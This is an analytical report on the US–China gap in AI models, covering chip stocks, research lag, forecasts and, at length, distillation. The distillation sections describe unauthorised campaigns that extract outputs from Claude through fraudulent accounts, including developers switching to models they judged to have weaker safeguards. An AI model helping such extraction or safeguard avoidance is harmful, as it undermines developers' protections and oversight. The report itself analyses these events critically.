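ChinaTalk published an earlier estimate of 452,000, but the agreement between the estimates is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on a 2024 model by the Center for a New American Security and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the same model. Trade statistics are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

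Rented capacity is the largest unknown in estimates of China's computing power. As of April 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centres, and cloud providers do not publish how much they rent out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is not a plausible estimate, because Chinese companies would have to rent more than half of what the main American cloud providers own. Even the lower bound would raise China's usable total by a third.

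Counting chips overstates how much computing power China's domestic production adds. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is much weaker, so together they would provide less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Production is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027, on assumptions it considered generous to Huawei.

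Huawei made about half of the domestic AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to testimony to Congress by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. Even if the other Chinese companies together matched Huawei's computing power, the total would be only about 8 per cent of Nvidia's. The largest site with Huawei chips that Epoch AI describes, Huawei Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

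### What chips can predict

A country's chip stock is a poor guide to the quality of its best current model, because one training run needs only a small share of it. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.2 million H100-equivalents could in theory complete DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's training in a little over two hours, GPT-5's in under two days and Grok 4's in 12 days. Nobody could link all those chips together, and they belong to many companies with customers to serve. But the calculation shows that China's best model is limited more by how many chips one developer can gather and spare for training than by the national total.

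The total matters more for how many copies of a model a country can run:

number of copies = computing power available ÷ computing power per copy

If two countries have equally good models that cost the same to run, the one with seven times the chips can run seven times as many copies. This becomes more important as models work for hours as agents, since more copies can write more software, search for more security flaws or run more AI experiments. Those experiments also affect how good later models are. A developer with few chips has to choose between experiments, training and paying customers. Even OpenAI faced this choice. Transformer quotes an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a training run of 10^27 operations would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

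On this argument, the American lead should grow as the difference in chips accumulates, but this depends on policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 in April, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

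### The argument from efficiency

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and Chinese models have stayed within about a year of the frontier for nearly all of that time. Chan cites several causes, including smuggling, overseas computing and distillation, but emphasizes efficiency. Chinese developers have had to get more from fewer chips, for example by storing a model's numbers at lower precision and simplifying how it handles long texts.

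A large gap in compute can also look small in use because error rates fall slowly as training compute grows. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from standard scaling results that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By the same relation, a developer with a seventeenth of the compute and the same methods makes only about 55 per cent more errors. Many customers can tolerate that difference, especially at a lower price. Efficiency also narrows the gap in how many copies of a model each developer can run, because halving the computing power a model needs doubles the number of copies the same chips can run.

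The leader can use efficient methods too. When DeepSeek publishes a better technique, American developers can apply it to many more chips, so shared improvements shorten the lag measured in months but do not reduce the ratio of effective compute. To gain a lasting advantage, Chinese developers would need methods that rivals cannot copy or that stop working at larger scale, and there is little evidence that they have either. Events since 2022 do not settle whether chip shortages will eventually hold China back, because it started the period with chips it had bought legally, Nvidia sold it specially weakened ones until 2025, and smuggling may have supplied a third of its total.

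The record is evidence against using compute ratios to estimate how many months apart today's models are. A method that gives a gap of 21 months when tests find six is measuring something other than capability. A sevenfold difference in chips is much more useful for estimating how many equally good models each country could run, provided Chinese companies rent closer to 670,000 H100-equivalents abroad than to 9 million.

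### A lag measured in research topics

Long before anyone compared chatbots, researchers measured national leads by counting papers and citations. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, converted such data into a lag in years. From 712,878 AI papers published between 2000 and 2019, they took the keywords of papers with only Chinese authors and of papers with only American authors. They compared the two lists for different years using

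similarity = shared keywords ÷ all keywords in the two lists

One estimate of China's lag behind the United States comes from matching each year's American research papers to the year when Chinese papers were most similar. The Chinese papers most like the American ones of 2007 appeared in 2016, a lag of nine years. The lag averaged 5.6 years for 2000 to 2009, then fell from five years in 2010 to one in 2015 and none in 2018.

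Part of that fall occurs because the papers stop in 2019, which limits the lag measured for 2018 to one year at most. For 2015 the limit was four years and the measured lag was one year, so the narrowing up to then is more credible. The similarity measure also depends on the number of keywords. If the American list has 1,000 keywords and the Chinese list 400, the similarity cannot exceed 0.4 even if every Chinese keyword is also on the American list. China published far fewer AI papers than the United States in the early 2000s and overtook it in 2014, so some of the early lag may reflect the number of papers instead of their topics.

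The same study found that a gap in quality remained. For most of the period, American papers appeared among the most-cited fifth at more than one and a half times the expected rate, while Chinese papers rose from about half the expected rate to nearly the expected rate.

Parity in research topics has not brought parity in models. Epoch AI's index put Chinese models 14 months behind in May 2024, six years after the lag in topics had supposedly vanished. Researchers can take up a new topic as soon as they read about it, but training a leading model also requires chips, money and engineering knowledge that companies may not publish. Min and colleagues note that industrial work is harder to study because companies are less likely to publish it. The finding still had some value as a forecast. A country whose researchers work on the same problems at the same time should be able to follow a new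 method quickly, and since 2023 China's lag in models has been measured in months, compared with the five or six years that separated the two countries' research topics in the 2000s.

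## How fast rivals copy, and what distillation does to the gap

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, on 20 January 2025. By thezvi's estimate, DeepSeek was then roughly eight months behind in general ability, about twice as long as it had taken to catch up with the newest technique.

Copying speed is measured as the time between when a new capability first appears and when a rival first reproduces it. It tracks a single skill, whereas a lag on an index compares whole models.

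| New capability | First shown | Reproduced in an open-weight model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI and Google, July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Completing UK AISI's 32-step network attack | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.3 months |
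| Mythos 5's results on UK AISI's better-defended networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | about 4 months |

Each of these times depends on what counts as a reproduction. DeepSeek and Alibaba both put previews of reasoning models online in November 2024, and counting these previews would cut the time in the first case to about ten weeks. The olympiad problems had been public for four months when DeepSeek reported its score. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in only one of ten attempts.

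A list like this also leaves out whatever nobody has copied yet, so averaging its entries makes copying look faster than it is. In July 2026, for example, the leading American models could often take full control of the target in ExploitBench's tasks, but Kimi K3 still could not do so in any of them, so the full length of that lag was not yet known.

### How distillation works

Distillation is one reason copying can be fast. A developer uses a strong "teacher" model to produce material for training a weaker "student". Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts this as authorised, along with distilling an open model whose licence permits it. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is about training on a competitor's model without permission.

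The developer gathers questions that exercise the skill it wants, such as programming tasks. The teacher model answers them, preferably showing its working. The developer checks the answers, for instance by running the code, then discards the bad ones and trains the student model to produce the good ones. Then it tests the student on fresh questions to find what still needs work.

In the training step, the student reads the teacher's answer one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

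loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ to the second, and so on. The loss is zero if the student was certain of every token. A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other tokens, which contain more information than the finished text. A rival usually gets only the text.

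Imitating a stronger model saves a great deal of searching. Suppose a student model can solve a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. If it learns by trial and error, it needs about a thousand attempts to find one success to learn from, but a teacher model that solves the problem half the time provides one in about two attempts. This makes the teacher's written-out reasoning very valuable. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes reasoning as among the most expensive capabilities to develop and collecting reasoning traces as a shortcut.

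A few thousand good answers can be enough for a useful experiment. Two months after o1-preview came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters reported the case in a review of Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

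A teacher model can also generate tasks or grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which gives the student a signal for learning by trial and error.

Distillation cannot replace the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. Reuters noted that distillation does not reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

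### Other ways to learn from a leader

Published papers are open to everyone, including the leader. Knowing that something is possible can help a follower even when the leader hides the method. OpenAI kept o1's raw reasoning secret but announced that the model improved with more trial-and-error training and more time to think. A rival that knows this can concentrate its computing power on one promising approach instead of many doubtful ones. Followers can also study a model's answers for hints about technique, which thezvi thinks Moonshot does alongside distillation.

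People who change employers bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) would have the most abrupt effect, since it would immediately eliminate the thief's lag behind that model. The thief would still need chips to run it and would not have learned how to build the next one. The accusations of 2026 mostly concern the use of models' outputs rather than the theft of weights.

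These channels start at different times. Distillation can begin as soon as a model is on sale. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Most of the roughly four months in the table must therefore go to collecting data, training and testing. Holding a model back delays distillation, but it does not delay the hint to rivals that such a model can be built.

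### Why a short lag can hide dependence

Suppose Birch, the follower in the invented example, makes some progress by itself and some by copying Alder, and can copy more when there is more left to copy:

Birch's yearly gain = own progress + r × score gap

Here r is how quickly Birch copies. If Alder keeps gaining at a steady rate, the gap settles where both companies gain equally fast:

score gap = (Alder's yearly gain − Birch's own progress) ÷ r

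In each row of the next table, Alder gains 12 points a year and Birch is 8 points, or eight months, behind.

| Birch's own progress per year | r | Lag today | Lag after a year without copying | Time to catch up if Alder stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 0 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 6 points | 0.75 | 8 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 0 points | 1.5 | 8 months | 20 months | never quite |

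Today's lag and Birch's current pace of 12 points a year are the same in all three rows. The rows differ only in what Birch could do without copying. If Alder stopped improving, Birch would slow down as it caught up in the second row, because it would have less and less to copy. In the third row, it would halve the remaining gap every five and a half months but never close it. A lag that copying keeps short is evidence of access to the leader's outputs, and no benchmark can show which row a follower is in. tilmanr and Schaeffer's objection to the usual lag figure rests on this problem.

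### What the American companies counted

OpenAI told American lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its capabilities and those of other American developers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). In June it told two senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

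The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are much larger. They cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives daily averages.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
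| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. (Anthropic may have picked the busiest fortnight.)

Not every exchange with Claude becomes a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers, so part of their traffic was ordinary use, though they saved some of it for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

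If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be about 750 billion tokens, or 5 per cent of the 15 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too little to replace general training, but a very large amount for the later stages, where the Shanghai researchers used about 10,000 examples.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored almost four points higher on Epoch AI's index than Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, even though Alibaba had many more exchanges. This suggests that the number of exchanges doesn't determine a model's quality, but it is weak evidence because K3 came out two months later. Alibaba's exchanges from June and July also came too late to help Qwen3.7-Max, which it released in May.

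Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid progress of these developers depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In September it added that it had found a significant gain in its own experiments, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it did not say how large the gain was. Only Anthropic can see the logs behind these claims. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it campaigns for the export controls that the claims support. The counts may still be accurate, but they only measure how much Chinese developers took, so they can't be used to work out how much it helped.

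### The charge against Moonshot, and the replies

On 22 July 2026, six days after Kimi K3 came out, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes the post. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation.

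Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training, because Anthropic released Fable 5 just 37 days before Moonshot released K3, and K3's general training data reportedly end in early 2026. Anthropic's September account also gives the charge little direct support. In it, Anthropic says Moonshot used mainly the Opus models of Claude, and the only attempt on Fable it describes in any detail is one by Zhipu, which gave up.

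China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. Distillation is widespread in both countries, but that does not support the denial. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

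The companies have said less. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers for *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although their base model would have taken in AI-written text from the web. Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own engineering. It says changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into ability as K2, released a year earlier. That is a little below the threefold yearly gain assumed above for shared progress in algorithms, so the claimed gain is not unusually large.

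### The 300 documents

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which describe software that automates distillation and specialist workers who prepare the training material. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba's researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

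This is the best evidence that the practice is common, because much of it comes from the people doing it, but it is poor evidence about the lag, since the published projects mostly concern small models and single skills. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

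### The argument from uneven results

A student model that learned mostly from one teacher should be weak in areas where the teacher refused to answer. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so The Decoder saw Kimi K3's weak cyber scores as support for the accusation. Anthropic's account of Zhipu also fits this pattern. It says Zhipu's staff gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

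But K3 was also far behind on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics. A general weakness on very hard problems would explain both results. About three months after K3, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic did not sell Mythos 5 to the public and saw no attempts to distil it. Moonshot either distilled the skill from some other model or developed it without distillation, and the second possibility counts against the idea that its models can do only what Anthropic allows Claude to demonstrate.

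Comparing stages of training may be more informative. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged K3's general training to be about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 and, after allowing for some other advantages, put its lag at about eight months. thezvi, who reports this estimate, put K3 as a whole about six months behind, with the later stages of training closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. If distillation accounted for the entire difference, it would have shortened K3's lag by about two months. But the two estimates are different people's impressions, and Moonshot's own work on the later stages must account for some of the difference.

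None of this evidence shows how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation. Finding out would require training the same model twice, once with outputs from American models and once without. A Chinese developer could do that on a small scale, but an outsider could not.

### The restrictions of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the US government began to cut off much of what Chinese developers had been borrowing. This outside change created a natural experiment that may show how the developers manage without that access. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report from The Information, *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, according to which Anthropic and OpenAI had started to police distillation far more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers said the newest American models gave weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

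A Commerce Department rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. It requires an export licence for American chips in a foreign data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s or 330 newer B200s provide, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). At that limit, one data centre would need about five months to deliver the 2,788,000 chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, and today's leading models need more. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule will not fully apply until mid-February 2027.

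Reports of delays came within days. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects 12 months or more between major releases, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

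Releasing models less often would increase Moonshot's lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as K3 was. The lag grows until the next release, so its average over a cycle is the lag on release day plus half the interval between releases. Lengthening that interval from six months to 12 would add three months to the average lag and six to the peak. China's national lag would grow by less, because other developers would release models in between.

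In October, before the chip rule, researchers at DeepSeek had estimated in internal discussions that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was three to six months, and could widen to nine if American companies shut off distillation completely. The nine months in Ahmed's headline probably comes from this estimate too. The estimate reached the public at third hand, but it comes from people who know how Chinese models are made, and it implies that distillation shortens the lag by three to six months.

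The faster the gap would widen without distillation, the more China depends on it. If the gap grew from four and a half months (the middle of the current range) to nine within a year, Chinese developers without distillation would be progressing at about 62 per cent of the American pace. If that took two years, the figure would be about 81 per cent.

### What would count for each view

If distillation is the main reason for the short lag, Chinese models should fall steadily further behind in 2027, first in the skills that the campaigns targeted most, such as coding, tool use and long agent tasks. If Chinese developers owe their position mostly to their own work, the lag should stay within its recent range despite the safeguards. A chip shortage would show up more in the size of new models, the time between releases and the number of customers a company can serve.

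The timing helps somewhat to tell the two causes apart. Models released before mid-February could still have used chips rented under the old rules, so any early slowdown is more likely to come from blocked distillation. But developers can keep training on answers they collected before September, and as those answers become outdated, the safeguards may begin to slow developers at about the same time as the chip rule does. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime, so it could easily have been late anyway.

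Comparing companies might help too. Moonshot trains mostly on rented chips abroad, whereas Z.ai has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips. If Moonshot fell behind and Z.ai did not, that would suggest that chips were the cause. But according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting, Moonshot has started to distil models from Google and Meta, so it has not really lost access to distillation. Tencent has also delayed its next model, and an analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed the chip curbs, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

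Chips and distillation also interact. A developer needs chips to train a student model on a teacher model's answers, and a developer short of chips gains more from answers it would otherwise need computing power to find. Losing both at once could therefore hurt a developer more than the two separate losses added together, and no division of the damage between them would be quite right.

The people reporting the delays are not neutral either, since an employee whose model is late has a reason to blame Washington and American officials have a reason to believe it. Test results in 2027 will be better evidence, provided that analysts allow for the pace of American releases. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened that autumn mainly because of new American models, when Chinese developers could still use most of the chips they had rented.

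## Estimates by executives, officials and forecasters

Most people learn of the AI gap from a number someone gave in an interview or before a committee of Congress. Such a number is worth little as evidence unless the speaker knows something that public benchmarks and release dates don't show. Comparing the estimates with the lag measured at the time gives some idea of whether the speakers did.

Estimates of the American lead over China have shrunk greatly. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022, just after the first export controls on chips. *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (DW, 2026) says China started up to five years behind. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, found that by January 2026 company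 heads and officials were mostly estimating the lead in months.

The last column of the table gives the lag calculated from Epoch AI's scores. Where it shows a range, the low end is usually measured from the next higher-scoring American model and the high end from the last American model that China had matched.

| Date | Speaker | Estimate of China's lag | Stated basis | Interest | Measured lag |
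|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | 2 years | Comparison with OpenAI | Leads a follower that needs American chips | 13 months |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | 2 to 3 years | No calculation | Invests in American AI | 14 months |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, head of the Chinese developer 01.AI | 3 months in some core technologies | DeepSeek's engineering | Sells Chinese AI | 3 to 6 months |
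| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | 3 to 6 months | No calculation | Argued against strict chip controls | 3 to 6 months |
| September 2025 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | "nanoseconds" | No calculation | Wants to sell chips to China | 5 to 6 months |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 6 months | No calculation | Competes with Chinese developers | 9 to 10 months |
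| January 2026 | Donald Trump, US president | US ahead "by a lot" | None | Defends his own record | 9 to 10 months |
| January 2026 | Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | 6 to 18 months to match a new US model | Public leaderboards | Policy analyst | See below |
| April 2026 | Kyle Chan, Brookings, to Congress | "several months or more" | Benchmarks, computing power | Policy analyst | Too vague to compare |
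| Spring 2026 | Commenter on an internet forum | Under 2 months, leaving out Mythos | One index | None known | 5 to 6 months in May |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | "caught up" | Kimi K3 | Policy analyst | 4 to 5 months |
| September 2026 | Kai-Fu Lee | 6 months | No calculation | Sells Chinese AI | 6 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Samm Sacks, Johns Hopkins University | "narrow and fragile" | None | Academic | 6 to 7 months |
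| October 2026 | DeepSeek researchers, internally | 3 to 6 months | Unknown | Not meant for the public | None yet |
| November 2026 | Kai-Fu Lee | 6 to 12 months | No calculation | Sells Chinese AI | None yet |

### The track record

Of these 15 estimates, two were too high, four were too low and four were about right. Three are too vague to check, and there is no measured lag to compare the other two with.

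The two high estimates, from Tsai and Schmidt, are the oldest. Both overstated the American lead by at least most of a year, and by more if they meant the time China would need to catch up with the American models of the day. Qwen2.5-72B, from Tsai's own company, Alibaba, outscored GPT-4o four months after OpenAI released it in May 2024. The experts of late 2022 overestimated the lead by even more.

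Since September 2025 the errors have run the other way, with estimates understating the gap. Huang's "nanoseconds" was a figure of speech, but it implied that the gap was negligible. Hassabis put it at only "a matter of months" on a CNBC podcast, as Gülen (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*, and told Bloomberg a few days later that it was six months. The best Chinese models were then nine to ten months behind. Later that month Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and the lag fell to between 5.7 and 7.6 months, a range that includes his estimate. It would be harsh to call the estimate bad, since someone who thinks in trends will often look wrong just before a follower's release.

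Fedasiuk made the opposite mistake by judging from a single release in the week it came out. According to Flanders-China, he wrote that Kimi K3 had disproved the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. That estimate was a little high for that week but about right by September.

The forum comment is one of the few estimates in the table with a fully stated basis, so readers can judge how much to believe it. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* compares Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The Chinese model scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and the American one 53, so the comment puts the gap at under two months. That estimate rests on a one-point lead on one index. A reply objected that programmers who used both models would notice a large difference, and that the best internal model is what counts in a race.

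Sheehan gave PolitiFact a forward-looking estimate of how long a Chinese company takes to match a new American model. The estimate can be checked against Epoch AI's scores.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model with a higher score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months |
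| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |

All three fall within his range of six to 18 months, though a range that wide is hard to miss.

These verdicts depend on the measure used. UK AISI put the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to ten months for most of 2025, a figure that NDTV and others reported as the gap between China and America. By that measure, Sacks's estimate was too low, as was Lee's March 2025 estimate of three months. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind when it came out, which makes Fedasiuk nearly right. The 2024 estimates were too far off to be right on any index.

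### Who gains from which number

Almost everyone who estimates the lead has a stake in the answer. Their estimates may still be honest, since people tend to enter a business or a policy debate because of what they already believe. But if interests drive what they say, people with different interests should give different estimates.

Huang's case fits best. He gave the shortest lag in the table, and Nvidia loses sales when the US government restricts exports. If China is already level, those restrictions cost money and achieve nothing. But Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, also stresses how close China is. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by distilling its models without permission. Anthropic can cite a small gap as evidence that the controls have loopholes,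 and Nvidia can cite it as evidence that they don't work, so a listener can't infer the speaker's interest from the estimate.

Sacks and Trump served in the same administration and both leaned towards looser export controls, but they gave different estimates of America's lead. Sacks put it at three to six months in June 2025, while arguing that overly strict controls could backfire. Trump said on 13 January 2026 that America was ahead "by a tremendous amount", on the day his administration allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chips to China. Both estimates could support the same policy, since a short lead made controls look futile and a long one made sales look safe.

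Chinese companies have reasons both to understate and to overstate how close they are to the leaders. A modest estimate lowers expectations for the next model and gives Washington less cause for alarm, but a company that is raising money or looking for customers would like to seem level with them. DeepSeek is a rare case in which public and private estimates can be compared. Its public estimate of April 2026 and its researchers' private one of October gave the same range. The two cover different skills and dates, but they give no sign that the company skewed its public figure.

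On the whole, the date of an estimate predicts its size better than the speaker's interest does. In spring 2024 the chairman of a Chinese company and an American investor who had long warned about Chinese competition both said about two years, and both were wrong in the same direction. Lee's estimates are stronger evidence because his position hardly changed. He told Reuters in March 2025 that he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind "in everything", but now put it three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in others (Mo and Wu). In September 2026 he said six months, and *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by November he was saying six to 12. The measured lag also rose between March 2025 and September 2026. Someone seeking only to promote Chinese AI would not have doubled his estimate in that time, or added,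 as Lee did, that America was "way ahead" on breakthroughs.

Fifteen estimates are too few for a proper test, and three of them are Lee's. They aren't a random sample either, because newspapers are more likely to print striking numbers than dull ones. They also aren't independent, presumably because many speakers repeat a figure they have heard. That would explain why "six months" recurs while the measured lag varies between three and ten months.

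Policy analysts, who have less to gain from a particular answer, gave the vaguest estimates. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan told a House committee that China's top models trailed by "several months or more", citing benchmarks in mathematics, coding and long agent tasks. Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Such caution is reasonable given how much the measurements disagree, but it also means that nobody can show these estimates to be wrong.

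### Forecasts that somebody can check

A forecast that names a threshold and a date is easier to score than an opinion about the present, but few forecasts name both. Lee told a conference in October 2025 that China would dominate consumer AI and robotics within years while America kept its lead in business use and research, according to VentureBeat. In his January interview, Hassabis raised the possibility that the two countries would diverge later as American infrastructure grew faster, according to investingLive's *China just months behind US AI models, DeepMind CEO says* (2026). Neither prediction gives a date by which it could be judged wrong. Ahmed's headline of November 2026, that Chinese models "may" fall behind by "up to" nine months, is compatible with any lag from zero to nine months.

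At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. His forecast has a stated probability and time frame, but one person's probability is hard to score even after the event, and the period won't end before 2029.

In July 2026, scaling01 recorded three guesses of Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index, then calculated the score from test results.

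| Forecaster | Guess | Score in September |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01's online community | 158 to 159 | 157.3 |
| The commentator Teortaxes | 157 to 158 | 157.3 |
| scaling01 | 156 to 157 | 157.3 |

Teortaxes made the closest guess, but the September score has an uncertainty interval five points wide, which is too wide to rank the three guesses. More importantly, none of them was off by more than 1.7 points, or about six weeks of progress. People who follow the benchmarks closely were far more accurate about a new model than that week's headlines about a vanished lead.

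The larger forecasts are still unresolved. scaling01's trend line projects that Chinese models will reach Claude Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on 7 March 2027, with a 90 per cent band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. Sentinel gives a 73 per cent chance of a Chinese model reaching 160 by March, but this is roughly what the trend line implies, so it adds little independent evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in the British cyber tests support an early date, but they cover only one skill, while the forecast is for the whole index.

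scaling01 also extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index, where Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models would pass American ones late that year. Those dates look doubtful since the gap widened in the autumn, and they may never have a clean result, because scaling01 drew the lines on a version of the index that Artificial Analysis has since replaced.

### What insiders know

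An executive at an American developer can see their own company's unreleased models, but not those of Chinese or American rivals. Hassabis, for example, knows when Google's unreleased models finished training and which experiments are going well, but he sees DeepSeek's models only when they are released. If he compares an internal Google model with a released Chinese one, he overstates the lag by however long the Chinese company keeps its models before release. If he compares two released models, he is using public information, and his job gives him no advantage over an outside analyst. None of the American executives in the table said which comparison they were making.

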